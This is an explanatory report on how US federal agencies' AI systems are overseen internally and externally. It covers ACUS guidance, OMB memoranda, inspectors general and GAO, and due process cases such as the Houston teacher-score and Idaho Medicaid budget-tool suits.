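# Internal and External Oversight of Government AI Systems

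## What internal and external oversight are, and where the line runs

Public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to judge benefit claims, choose whom to investigate, analyze data and answer the public's questions. Oversight of these systems means checking that they work, comply with the law and treat people fairly, and making sure someone acts on the findings. Internal oversight is the work of people who answer to the head of the agency that uses the system. Courts, legislatures and audit offices, which the agency head cannot direct, carry out external oversight.

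In December 2020, the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal advisory body, set out this division in *Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a statement whose last section covers oversight. ACUS studies how federal agencies make decisions and advises them, the President, Congress and the Judicial Conference, which sets policy for the federal courts. It cannot compel anyone to follow its advice. Its voting assembly includes a chair whom the President appoints and the Senate confirms, ten other presidential appointees, and 50 senior officials whom agency heads designate, so much of its advice on overseeing agencies comes from agency officials. ACUS remains active, and its *Adoption of Recommendations* (2026) reports that the assembly adopted four new recommendations on January 21, 2026.

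A committee of members and outside experts met four times to write the AI statement. It drew on two reports that ACUS had commissioned, one of which found that nearly half the agencies in its survey used or had experimented with AI tools. The statement mostly lists matters that agencies "should consider". Mark Thomson and John Cooney, both of ACUS, defended this approach in The Regulatory Review's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Administrative Agencies*. They argued that advice about particular tools would quickly go out of date, and that each agency must make its own policy choice about how to trade accuracy against speed or public acceptance.

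ACUS predicted, without offering evidence, that the demands of external oversight will shape the internal mechanisms that agencies build. It recommended that agencies keep outside reviewers in mind while they make and document decisions about AI. Four years later, ACUS's *Using Algorithmic Tools in Regulatory Enforcement* (2024) again paired internal and external oversight.

### The actors and their powers

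Eight actors carry out most of the oversight. The agency runs the AI system, and its head is accountable for it. Within the agency, a Chief AI Officer has two duties that are in tension. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* describes these as ensuring compliance with AI policy and championing the agency's AI strategy. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), a White House office, writes the rules for federal use of AI. The current rules are in a memorandum from its director to agency heads, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025).

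An inspector general audits and investigates a department from within and reports to both its head and Congress. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits agencies for Congress. Congress writes the laws that agencies act under and approves their funding. Courts hear cases from people who say an agency treated them unlawfully. An ombuds takes complaints and tries to settle them but cannot impose a result.

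What each can do falls under five verbs.

| Actor | Ask | Publish | Stop a system | Fund | Punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency head | Any employee | Chooses what to release, within disclosure law | Yes | Divides the agency's budget | Disciplines staff |
| Chief AI Officer | The offices that run AI systems | With the head's consent | As far as the head and OMB's rules allow | No | No |
| OMB | Requires plans and reports from agencies | Yes | Through rules that agencies must follow | Shapes budget requests and releases appropriated money | Through the budget |
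| Inspector general | Reads agency records directly and issues subpoenas | Yes | No, recommends | No | No, refers suspected crimes to prosecutors |
| GAO | Audits at Congress's request or on its own authority | Yes | No, recommends | No, but can sue over money illegally withheld | No |
| Congress | Hearings and subpoenas | Yes | By statute, or by refusing money | Yes | Contempt and impeachment |
| Courts | Order the agency to produce its record, once someone sues | Yes | Yes | No | Contempt |
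| Ombuds | Looks into complaints | Sometimes | No | No | No |

Auditors look most closely at how a system works but cannot shut it down, while courts can do so only after someone sues. An external finding therefore usually needs a second body to enforce it, and it can reach that body only if someone releases it.

### A test for the line

An office's address is a poor guide to which side of the line it is on. Four questions do better:

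1. Who appoints and removes the reviewer?
2. Who pays?
3. Who can suppress the finding?
4. Who receives it?

Oversight is internal if the agency head appoints, pays and can remove the reviewer, and can suppress the findings. It is external if the head has none of these powers. When the head has only some of them, the oversight should count as internal if the head can suppress findings and external otherwise. The powers over appointment, removal and pay matter largely because they let the head suppress findings indirectly. A head who can dismiss a reviewer or cut their funding may never need to hide a report, because nobody will write it.

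GAO is the clearest example of external oversight because no agency head has a role in choosing or removing its leader. According to GAO's *Acting U.S. Comptroller General*, a commission of ten congressional leaders recommends at least three candidates, the President typically nominates one of them, and the Senate confirms the nominee for a single 15-year term. Removal requires impeachment or a joint resolution of Congress, on grounds listed in the statute, such as neglect of duty (FindLaw, *31 U.S.C. § 703*).

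The President does choose the head of GAO, though. On November 16, 2026, President Trump nominated Eric Ueland, a deputy director of OMB, to the post, which has had an acting occupant since December 2025. Democrats called the choice an attempt to avoid congressional oversight (Rosenberg, 2026, *Trump Nominates a Loyalist to Key Watchdog Role*). A Senate committee aide said the nomination had bypassed the bipartisan selection process (Heckman, 2026, *Trump's GAO pick was a done deal before Congress got a say*). A week later, confirmation was still in doubt (Heckman, 2026, *Trump's pick to run GAO faces confirmation hurdles in lame-duck Congress*). If Ueland is confirmed, however, the President could not dismiss him, and so would have much less hold over him than over a reviewer he could both choose and remove.

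Inspectors general are harder to classify as internal or external. The U.S. Code's *§ 403. Appointments* places an inspector general under the "general supervision" of the agency head, which sounds internal, but it also bars the head from preventing an audit, investigation or subpoena. Some agencies have an exception for national security.

The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026) counts 70 inspectors general. The President appoints 35 with the Senate's consent, and the heads of the bodies under review appoint the other 35. Whoever appoints an inspector general can also remove them, in most cases after giving Congress 30 days' notice and what the Congressional Research Service's *Removal of Inspectors General* (2025) quotes as "detailed and case-specific reasons". President Trump did not follow this rule when he dismissed 18 inspectors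 general early in 2025. Funding is split in a similar way, with inspectors general at the large departments receiving a separate appropriation that the department cannot quietly divert, while at smaller bodies the money comes from the agency's own account.

An inspector general at a large department is therefore external on the first three questions. The answer to the fourth is mixed, because the findings go to the agency head but also to Congress and the public. An inspector general at a small agency, such as the National Endowment for the Humanities, depends on the agency under review for both job and budget, but still counts as external because the findings are published. The Inspector General Act requires the office to post audit reports on its website within three days of submitting them in final form to the agency head. Twice a year, the agency head must also send the inspector general's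 summary report to Congress, and may add comments but not change it.

That protection depends partly on funding. In September 2025, OMB declined to release money for the council that serves all the inspectors general. The council's shared website of reports was offline for more than a month, along with a number of individual offices' sites that it hosted, and the Congressional Research Service notes that many agencies' reports were not widely available during that time. Withholding the money had some of the same effect as ordering inspectors general to bury findings, though nobody had given such an order.

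OMB is also hard to classify, for a different reason. It is external to the agency, because an agency head does not appoint OMB's director, pay its staff or control what it publishes. But it is internal to the executive branch. OMB and most agency heads serve the same President, and when the President wants a system to run, OMB has little reason to expose the system's faults. ACUS left OMB off its list of external overseers and cited OMB's circulars as things agencies should consider in their internal reviews. Treating OMB as internal is more useful for a person whom the system has harmed.

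An agency privacy officer is a clear example of internal oversight. The officer may apply demanding laws, such as the Privacy Act of 1974, and have strong professional views about them, but the agency head fills the post, funds it and receives the advice. Unless a statute requires disclosure or lets the officer report separately to Congress, the head can ignore the advice without disclosing it.

When an agency hires a contractor to audit a model, the audit is internal if the agency picks the firm, pays it and owns the report, even though the firm has its own offices, staff and reputation. If the same firm does the same audit under contract to the inspector general, the audit is external. ACUS suggests that agencies seek help from private evaluators to find defects. Such help may be very good, but it adds expertise without making the oversight independent of the agency.

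The test also conflicts with one of ACUS's labels. ACUS counts "externally facing" ombuds as external oversight and internally facing ones as internal, but these terms only describe whose complaints the office hears. An ombuds whom the agency head hires, pays and can silence is an internal overseer, even if the office hears complaints from the public.

A fair objection to any test of this kind is that it cannot measure character. In 1989 GAO, asked to judge whether one inspector general had been independent, wrote that independence is largely "a state of mind of the auditor", which outsiders cannot easily assess. A timid inspector general may publish nothing that anyone would want to suppress, and a stubborn privacy officer may resign in public. The four questions only identify who would need courage for a finding to become public.

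### Two reports on one flaw

Suppose an agency uses a model to pick benefit claims for fraud investigation, and the model wrongly flags people who have recently changed their surname. A data scientist on the Chief AI Officer's staff and an auditor in the inspector general's office independently discover the problem from the same data. Both describe it accurately and recommend the same fix. The agency head can suppress the data scientist's memo but not the auditor's report.

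The memo and the auditor's report describe the same flaw, and neither author can shut the model down. With only the memo, the agency head can repair the model, dispute the finding, or do nothing and hope. The auditor's report makes doing nothing much riskier, because a congressional committee can ask about it and a claimant's lawyer can cite it. The prospect of the report also gives the head a new reason to take the memo seriously, since an agency that repaired the model in March will be much easier to defend when the report appears in the summer.

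One advantage of the memo is that engineers may talk more freely to a colleague whose notes stay inside the agency than to an auditor who publishes, so the data scientist could well hear of the next flaw sooner. Even if the agency buries the memo, an inspector general can still find it, because inspectors general have direct access to agency records. One who finds it a year later will learn that the model was faulty and, worse, that the agency knew.

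### What falls outside the term

People often use "human oversight" in a different sense, to mean a person who approves or rejects each output before it takes effect. ACUS discusses this role separately, under "decisional authority", and warns that operators may give the system too much responsibility and fail to notice its errors. A caseworker who clicks "approve" on each flag is part of the system under review. The overseer's job is to find out how often the caseworker catches a bad flag, and whether the model and caseworker together do better than the agency's previous process.

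Regulation of private AI companies is also a separate subject, because this report concerns who oversees the government's own use of AI. AGORA's *Memo 25-21*, an entry in a database of AI policies, classifies OMB's memorandum as applying mainly to government rather than to the private sector. The two subjects overlap when an agency buys its model. An inspector general's authority can extend to contractors, but a vendor's trade secrets may still prevent reviewers from examining a system. For this reason, ACUS advised agencies not to contract for proprietary systems unless people inside and outside the agency will have adequate access to information about them.

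### Two directions of influence

ACUS's prediction is about how outside demands affect work inside agencies. ACUS lists three complaints that a person might bring to court about an agency's AI: that it denied due process, that its result was arbitrary, or that the system amounts to a new rule on which the public never had a chance to comment. An agency worried about a due process claim has reason to build in notice and a way to appeal, while one worried about a charge of arbitrariness has reason to record why it trusts the model. Evidence is needed to tell whether agencies respond this way or only produce documents that make it look as if they have.

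Internal oversight also affects what external oversight can find. An auditor who arrives two years after a decision can test only what the agency kept, and if nobody recorded which data the system used or which version was running, there may be little to examine. ACUS urged agencies to track their data and to re-examine systems as they change. Its advice to document decisions with reviewers in mind suggests that these practices help agencies fare better under outside review, though ACUS did not say so. Good records may help an agency defend a sound decision, but they may equally help a court see that a decision was unsound. The public has reason to want both, though the agency will count only the first as a success.

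## How agencies organize internal oversight

OMB prescribes the routine that produces much of the paperwork an auditor or a court will later want from a federal agency. The current version is memorandum M-25-21, which OMB Director Russell Vought issued on April 3, 2025. It applies to nearly every executive agency, including independent regulators. It does not cover national security systems, and the intelligence agencies need not follow its safeguards for risky AI. M-25-21 also states that it creates no rights for the public, so a person harmed by an AI system cannot enforce it directly.

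### Officers, boards and plans

Each agency head had 60 days to name a Chief AI Officer, who could be an existing official such as the chief information officer. The officer advises the agency head, keeps the list of AI systems and sets up checks on the riskier ones. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the new policy also describes these officers as "change agents and AI advocates."

The roughly two dozen major agencies listed in the Chief Financial Officers Act had 90 days to convene an AI governance board. The deputy secretary chairs the board, the Chief AI Officer is vice-chair, and the members come from offices such as privacy, civil rights, budget and legal counsel. A deputy secretary can usually settle disputes between offices that a Chief AI Officer cannot. Some agencies have been slow to set up their boards. In September 2026, an inspector general was still urging the Small Business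 Administration to create one, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

Every agency that uses AI then had 180 days, until September 30, 2025, to publish a compliance plan, and must publish another every two years until 2036. FedScoop found about 20 plans after the deadline. The plans mostly restate OMB's instructions, but they can also contain promises that go further. For example, the National Law Review reported that the National Archives promised to exempt systems from OMB's safeguards only in "exceptional circumstances". An auditor can hold an agency to such a promise even though OMB didn't ask for it.

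An agency's AI use case inventory is a yearly list of the AI it is running, testing or building. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists the questions agencies answer for each entry, including what problem the AI is meant to solve, who supplied it, what data went into it, and whether it uses personal information. Agencies can report 20 everyday uses as a group instead of individually, including summarizing a long report and drafting a document. They may leave an entry out of the public version where disclosure law allows, but OMB forbids withholding one to hide inefficiency or a violation of law, or to avoid embarrassment. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to file an inventory.

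### When a system counts as high-impact

OMB's demanding rules apply only to high-impact AI. Under Vought's definition, a system is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for what an agency decides or does, and the consequences are legal, binding, material or significant for any of these:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs
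- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including classified information.

OMB presumes that AI meets the definition if it is used for any of 15 purposes, which include diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, deciding on benefits, detecting fraud against government services and screening job applicants. An official who thinks a system used for one of these purposes does not meet the definition must explain why in writing to the Chief AI Officer. The Chief AI Officer can reverse the official's decision at any time and must show the explanation to OMB on request. The agency must also publish a summary.

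Most disagreements are about what "a principal basis" means. Vought wrote that a system can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision, but also that AI can contribute to an important decision without being a principal basis for it. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring policy for the federal workforce, interpreted the phrase narrowly. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) quotes OPM's reasoning that an output is generally not a principal basis when an official "independently reviews supporting data, evaluates the decisional logic, and adopts" the work. Under this interpretation, the safeguards usually will not apply to AI that assesses and recommends applicants. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, said the memo was meant for "overly cautious" agencies that had treated all AI in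 hiring as high-impact.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clear instructions but rightly objected that a tool can strongly affect an outcome and still avoid the high-impact label. If a tool ranks 500 applicants and an official carefully reads only the top 20 files, the official has independently reviewed those 20 people, but the tool has in effect rejected the other 480. OPM's test works only if someone checks what officials read, and OMB's rules don't require an agency to check once it has decided that a system is not high-impact.

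### Minimum practices, waivers and the duty to stop

By April 3, 2026, agencies had to put seven minimum practices in place for every high-impact system and document that they had done so:

1. Test the system before deployment, against realistic outcomes.
2. Complete an impact assessment.
3. Monitor the system for poor performance and harm.
4. Train the people who operate it.
5. Keep suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable.
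6. Give people affected by its decisions timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. Let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

The impact assessment contains most of the information an outsider would want. The agency uses it to state the system's purpose and expected benefit compared with existing processes, describe the data, identify possible effects on privacy and civil rights, list the costs, and schedule the next assessment. An agency reviewer who did not work on the system then adds comments, and an official signs to accept the risk.

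Vought told agencies to place the power to accept risk at "the lowest appropriate level" and encouraged them to give it to whoever is responsible for the program's results. That person probably understands the program best, but also has a deadline to meet and a reason to want the system running. They must receive the reviewer's comments before they sign, but the reviewer can't veto their decision.

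Only an agency's Chief AI Officer can waive one or more of the practices for a particular system. The officer must find in writing that complying would either increase the overall risk to safety or rights or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and confirm each year that it is still justified, and the agency must publish a summary.

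Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration, the Chief AI Officer has certified them, and the agency applies the minimum practices where practicable. OMB gave no figure for scale or duration, so an agency could keep a fairly large system in the pilot stage for a long time.

If a high-impact system does not comply, and no waiver or exemption applies, the agency must safely stop using it. OMB can ask for evidence of compliance, but the agency is the first to judge whether its own system complies.

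### Getting information from vendors

To assess a system properly, an agency needs to know how it works, but a contractor often holds that information. Contractors helped build 72% of the deployed federal AI systems for which agencies gave details, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). When a vendor will not share its code or data, M-25-21 directs the agency to test the system from outside, either by querying it and studying the answers or by giving the vendor test data to run and return the results. These tests can show that a model makes a certain kind of error without showing why.

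Agencies are best placed to secure better access before they sign a contract. OMB issued a memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, on the same day as M-25-21. It gave agencies 200 days to prepare contract terms on ownership and the use of government data, according to FEDmanager's *New White House AI Guidance Focuses on American Products, Reviewing Risk*. OMB later cited M-25-22 when it advised agencies to consider requiring new disclosures whenever a vendor adds new AI features to a product. Without such a term, an agency may be relying on tests of a version the vendor has since replaced.

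For large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, the later rules are more specific. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, requires agencies to ask vendors for four things:

- an acceptable use policy
- a summary of the model, system or data, which often covers training, known risks and test scores
- guidance for users
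- a way for users to report bad outputs.

Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to write this into their purchasing procedures. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

M-26-04 enforces an executive order against what President Trump called "woke AI". Its two principles are that models should be truthful and ideologically neutral. An agency may ask a vendor for more than the four basic items, such as the vendor's own bias tests, but should keep its requests relevant to those principles. Where practicable, it should also avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. Many agencies buy through resellers, who can pass on only what the original developer is willing to give them. The agency can make disclosure a condition of payment, which gives it some leverage. But the memorandum offers little help to an agency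 that wants to know whether a model treats claimants fairly, and it imposes no duties on the buyer of a simple fraud-scoring model, because it is not a language model.

### The older layer beneath

Agencies managed the risks of computer systems long before OMB wrote rules for AI, and their older duties still apply. For a system to get an authorization to operate, the team responsible for it writes a security plan, assessors test whether the protections work, and a senior official reads the results and formally accepts the remaining security risk. Inspectors general evaluate agencies' information security every year, so they already know where to find these records.

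Security officials mainly check whether an attacker could steal data or disrupt the system. A model can pass that review even if it is wrong about half the people it scores. In 2024, OMB tried to combine security review with AI evaluation by requiring agencies to include their independent evaluation of risky AI in a release process such as the authorization to operate. The rules issued under OMB Director Russell Vought keep the two reviews separate, and a system may need approval from two officials who never discuss it with each other.

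The E-Government Act of 2002 also requires agencies to write a privacy impact assessment for many systems that hold personal information, explaining what they collect, why, and with whom they share it. The AI impact assessment should refer to this document, and the inventory links to it if it is public. GAO wants OMB to do more about privacy in its AI guidance, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance*.

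In enterprise risk management, senior officials rank the main threats to the whole agency's work and decide which deserve money and attention. An AI system that handles a million claims may belong on that list, but the officials won't add it unless the Chief AI Officer or the program's managers tell them about it.

### A hypothetical: the claims model goes through the steps

Suppose the agency whose model wrongly flags people with new surnames had completed every step before using the model. The table shows the document each step would have produced and the outside reviewer most likely to ask for it.

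| Step | What happens | Document left | Who later asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief AI Officer | Takes charge of the proposal | Entry in the officer's central list | GAO |
| Governance board | Discusses whether to buy the model | Minutes | Inspector general |
| Compliance plan | Describes how the agency will check such systems | Published plan | GAO |
| Purchase | Vendor agrees to testing but keeps its code secret | Contract and vendor's documentation | Inspector general |
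| Security and privacy | Officials approve the computer system and its use of claimants' data | Authorization to operate, privacy impact assessment | Inspector general |
| High-impact determination | Agency accepts the label | Record of the determination | Congress |
| Testing | Staff run old claims with known outcomes through the model | Test results and plan for reducing risks | Court |
| Impact assessment | A statistician from another office comments on the surname problem | Assessment with the comments attached | Inspector general |
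| Risk acceptance | The head of the benefits program signs | Signed approval | Congress |
| Waiver | Chief AI Officer excuses the model from public feedback | Written reasons and public summary | Congress |
| Inventory | Agency lists the model | Public entry | Congress |
| Monitoring | Staff check the flags every three months | Monitoring reports | GAO |
| Appeal | A claimant contests a stopped payment | Case file | Court |
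| Duty to stop | Agency suspends the model after missing a required check | Suspension order | Inspector general |

The agency might first go wrong in deciding whether to label the model high-impact. It would have a weak case for refusing the label, because fraud detection is on OMB's list and the model's score is the main reason for opening an investigation. If the agency withholds payments while it investigates, a flag alone can leave someone without rent money. An official could argue that the investigator, not the model, decides whether anyone has committed fraud, but that is true only of the final decision.

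The statistician has warned that the model flags too many people who recently changed their surname. The program head can delay the launch, ask the vendor for a fix or sign anyway. Signing may be defensible if the model is still better than what it replaces and the agency has a plan to protect the people it wrongly flags, but the file will then show the warning directly above the program head's signature.

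A reviewer will also want the individual flags, but the agency may not have kept them. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, issued in August 2026, advises that whether AI material is a federal record depends on how the agency uses it, for example whether it relies on the material to make a decision. A score that triggers an investigation should qualify. But agencies may destroy "intermediary" records once they have created the next record in the process. If the agency classified the scores as intermediary, it could delete each one when the investigator's report was complete, and an auditor would find the investigations but not the reason for them.

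### What changed from the 2024 rules

OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or M-24-10, used separate categories for AI that affected safety and AI that affected rights, where there is now a single category. Agencies had to follow a common set of minimum practices for both, and additional minimum practices for AI that affected rights. They had until December 1, 2024, to comply, though OMB could extend the deadline by up to a year.

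Much of the structure remained after the change of administration, including Chief AI Officers, boards and inventories, and the grounds for a waiver are word for word the same. Anex-Ries noted in IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards* that a single category is also easier to apply because an agency has only one determination to make.

The threshold is now higher, however, because in 2024 a system could qualify if it "significantly influenced" an outcome, even if it was not a principal basis for the decision. Agencies also no longer have to give up a system whose benefits do not meaningfully outweigh its risks, review each system at least once a year, or offer people a way to opt out. The 2024 rules also had no general exemption for pilots.

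In the claims model, a recent change of surname is a partial proxy for sex, because women change their surnames more often than men, usually on marriage or divorce. Under M-24-10, the agency had to check whether any attribute in its data could act as a proxy, test whether the model performed worse for some groups, and stop using it for decisions if it could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination. Today the agency must still consider civil rights and plan how to reduce any unlawful discrimination it anticipates. A careful reviewer would find the surname problem under either set of rules, but a hurried one was more likely to find it under M-24-10, because it specifically required a check for proxies.

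The old rules also required agencies to tell people when AI had led to a decision against them, such as a finding of fraud. M-25-21 drops that requirement but still provides for appeals. Claimants who lose a benefit will normally be told of the loss, but they may never learn that AI led to it, and so may not think to challenge the model.

The 2025 rules are stronger in one respect. OMB now requires the impact assessment to include the reviewer's comments and the signature of the person who accepts the risk, neither of which was on the 2024 list of required contents. An investigator can now use the assessment to find out who approved a system and what they had been told.

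### How far agencies have got

The latest consolidated inventory covers 2025 and came out on April 14, 2026. It lists 3,611 uses of AI at 56 agencies, up 105% from 1,757 a year earlier, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that 1,818 of them, about half, were deployed or in a pilot. Brookings counted 41 agencies and calculated growth of 69%, because it used a larger total for 2024. Some of the growth comes from better reporting. FedScoop found that NASA went from fewer than 20 entries to 425.

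Agencies labeled 445 of these uses high-impact, or 12.3%. In 2024, under the old categories, they had flagged 351, or 16.5%. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years, and 85% of those flagged in 2024 kept their status. Agencies downgraded 32, including tools the FBI uses to triage threats. In more than half of these cases, agencies said the output was not the principal basis for a decision. OMB's phrase is "*a* principal basis", which allows a system to share that role with a human.

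In their inventories, agencies left out some of the required information about safeguards for more than 85% of deployed high-impact systems. Some of the unreported safeguards may still exist. The inventories were also due in January, more than two months before the deadline for the safeguards. After that deadline passed, FedScoop asked 28 agencies about it. Some, including the Labor Department, NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, had met it. Others had reclassified systems or still had work to do, and a few appeared to have missed it entirely.

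Waivers are harder to count. Agencies had to post a summary of each active waiver on their websites by April 3, 2026, but OMB's inventory form has no question about waivers, and its instructions do not provide for a published total. OMB could publish one, since agencies must report every waiver to it. Until it does, anyone who wants to know how often agencies waive the safeguards has to check each agency's website.

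OMB had issued no new memorandum on AI governance by late June 2026, according to the White House list. OPM's August memo on hiring did more to change how the rules work in practice, although it left their text unchanged. It also gave agencies sample language for justifying a waiver, which will save time but may result in every agency submitting the same justification.

### What ACUS adds

ACUS's 2020 statement is much shorter than OMB's rules, but it raises three matters that OMB treats lightly or leaves out.

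ACUS advised that the question for oversight will often be whether an AI system outperforms the alternatives, including the way the agency works now. OMB also asks for a comparison with existing processes, but only as part of describing the system's benefits, so an agency could comply by showing that the model is cheaper. Suppose that investigators used to open 1,000 cases a month based on tips and experience, and found fraud in 80. With the claims model, they open 1,000 and find fraud in 150. The model's 850 errors are an improvement on the investigators' 920. The agency should also make the comparison for particular groups. If 200 of the flagged people had recently changed their surname, and only four of them had committed fraud, then the model is right about that group 2% of the time, against 8% for the old method overall.

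ACUS also wanted agencies to plan how to pay for oversight. Vought told agencies to allocate appropriate resources, and the impact assessment covers the AI's direct costs and any savings, but neither requires an agency to set money aside for checking the system once it is running. In the hypothetical agency, the fraud program would probably pay for the quarterly checks from its own budget. Because the checks don't find fraud, they would be an obvious candidate for cuts when money is short.

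Finally, ACUS advised agencies to decide how they will respond to what their oversight finds. OMB requires agencies to make "appropriate mitigations" when monitoring reveals a problem, and to stop using the system if proper mitigation is impossible. But it leaves the agency to decide what is appropriate, and how soon to act, after the problem has been found, when the people deciding have the most to lose. The claims agency could instead decide before launch that if the model's error rate for any group exceeds a set level, the program head will suspend the flags for that group within a week and reopen the cases of people already under investigation.

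## What courts ask of a decision made with AI

Federal courts have no separate test for government decisions made with AI. Judges apply rules that they and Congress wrote for human officials, most of them before 1990. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) listed three complaints, which are denial of due process, arbitrariness, and making a rule without public comment. An agency needs different internal work to answer each one.

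The best-known early rulings involve state and local agencies and fairly simple software, in one case a spreadsheet. They are still useful guides for federal agencies because the constitutional test is the same and the judges cared more about how the software affected people than about how sophisticated it was.

### Due process

The Constitution forbids the government from taking someone's property without due process of law. Property includes a job under contract and benefits that a person already receives. The Supreme Court has not settled whether people applying for a benefit have the same protection.

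To decide how much process a person is due, courts use a balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which a man argued that the government should have given him a hearing before it cut off his disability benefits. Judges weigh three factors:

1. what the person stands to lose
2. the risk that the current procedure will produce a mistake, and how much extra safeguards would reduce that risk
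3. the government's interest, including the cost and trouble of those safeguards.

Eldridge lost because the Court thought a written review before the cutoff and a full hearing afterward were enough. The two sides disagreed about how often the government got such cases wrong. Their figures for reversed decisions ranged from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending largely on whether they counted every decision or only appealed ones.

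The hypothetical claims model shows how an error rate affects the balance. It flags 1,000 people a month, 850 of them wrongly, and the agency withholds payments while it investigates. Suppose a caseworker could check each flag before the payment stops, at $40 per check, and would catch 60% of the wrong ones. Suppose the delay also means paying each of the 150 real fraudsters another $300. The agency would spend $85,000 to spare 510 people a wrongful stop, or about $167 per person. That is worth spending if each of them would otherwise miss a $900 payment when the rent is due. But if testing had shown only 20 wrong flags in every 1,000, the same check would spare 12 people and cost $334,000, or nearly $28,000 per person, and a judge might well let the agency stop payments first and hear appeals later.

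Judges rarely do this calculation explicitly, and they can't quantify everything a person loses. But an agency that has never measured its error rate has no good answer when a judge asks about the risk of mistakes.

#### Houston: scores that teachers could not check

From 2011 to 2015, the Houston school district rated teachers partly by a "value-added" score, a statistical estimate of how much their students had improved on standardized tests compared with the state average. A software company, SAS, calculated the scores and kept its method a trade secret. The district aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and it defined effectiveness by these scores. Nine teachers and their union sued in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*.

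According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the school district admitted that it did not verify or audit teachers' scores and that no teacher could reproduce their own. The teachers' expert couldn't reproduce them either, despite seeing far more of the code than a teacher could. The district had also told teachers that it would not promptly correct a known mistake, because SAS would have to rerun the analysis for the whole district at the district's expense, and everyone else's score might change.

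Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests after the samples were destroyed. An appeals court had ruled that the controllers should have been able to test the samples themselves, and Smith thought teachers were likewise entitled to test their scores. He wrote that SAS could keep its secrets, but that the district could not use secret algorithms to make high-stakes employment decisions if doing so denied people due process.

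Smith let this claim proceed without deciding the case. He rejected the teachers' other claims, including one that the scores were an irrational way to judge teaching. A policy survives such a claim if it has any rational link to a legitimate goal, and Smith accepted that governments may use "blunt tools". The teachers could therefore complain that SAS might have miscalculated a score, but not that a correctly calculated score was a poor measure of their work.

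The district settled in October 2017. According to a union press release that the education historian Diane Ravitch (2017) reposted, the district agreed not to use value-added scores to fire a teacher who cannot independently test or challenge the score. The national union, the AFT, said the district also agreed to pay $237,000 in legal costs and to set up a panel that included teachers to advise on appraisals.

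#### Idaho: a formula that nobody tested

In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, adults with developmental disabilities challenged the "budget tool" that Idaho used to cap Medicaid spending on each person's care at home. An assessor filled in a form about the person's needs, and a spreadsheet converted the answers into dollars. Idaho changed the formula in July 2011, and many budgets fell. Notices gave each person the new amount but did not explain the cut, according to Midpage, a legal research service. When people asked why, the state said the reasons were trade secrets, according to the ACLU of Idaho, which represented the plaintiffs.

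The lawsuit revealed the tool's history, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes. State staff started with the records of 3,512 people but used only 733, about a fifth, because so many of the others contained errors or gaps. One record put a single person's budget at $24 million. Staff knew the tool needed recalculating every year, but they had not done it. They had also never checked how many people received too little, although one official estimated up to 10% and another about 15%. When the state still let people ask for a human to reconsider their budgets, 62% of the reconsidered budgets rose.

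The gap between 15% and 62% probably has the same cause as the gap in Mathews, which is that people with a bad result are more likely to ask for a review. An agency that reports only the overall rate will understate how badly it treats the people who complain, while critics who quote only the appeals will overstate how badly it treats people overall. Judge Lynn Winmill cited both numbers. He concluded from the estimates of 10% to 15% that hundreds of people had too little money for their care, and he treated the 62% as a further reason to doubt the tool.

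Winmill ruled that the tool was so unreliable that it violated due process, and that the appeal process could not make up for the tool's errors. Officials could raise a budget only to protect someone's "health and safety", a phrase nobody had defined in writing. Hearing officers had no power to change a budget. Participants could look at the booklet the assessor had used to score them but could not use it at the hearing, because a publisher owned the copyright. Winmill ordered the state to write standards, give reasons, let people use the relevant pages of the booklet, and make sure everyone who appealed had a competent helper. He also told the state to agree with the plaintiffs' lawyers on a plan to improve the tool and test it regularly.

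A program manager testified that Idaho had always meant to test the tool, but that its lawyers had advised it to stop testing during the lawsuit. The advice may have seemed prudent, since the other side could have used any bad result as evidence, but it also left the state with no test results to show the judge.

The parties settled in 2016, but the ACLU of Idaho reports that the state has still not introduced a fair system. In 2024 the court appointed a special master to speed up the work. When Idaho considered a different assessment tool, its publisher wanted to keep the manual from the people being assessed. Magistrate Judge Candy Dale called that "antithetical to principles of due process", in a ruling quoted by the ACLU of Idaho.

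#### What an agency would need in its file

A federal agency preparing for a due process claim should know its error rate, both overall and for groups such as people who have changed their surname. Its notices should give the actual reasons for a decision, and the official who hears an appeal needs the power to change the result. The agency also needs a contract that lets it show an affected person enough information to find a mistake. OMB's minimum practices cover testing and appeals but not notices, so an agency could follow them fully and still send notices like Idaho's.

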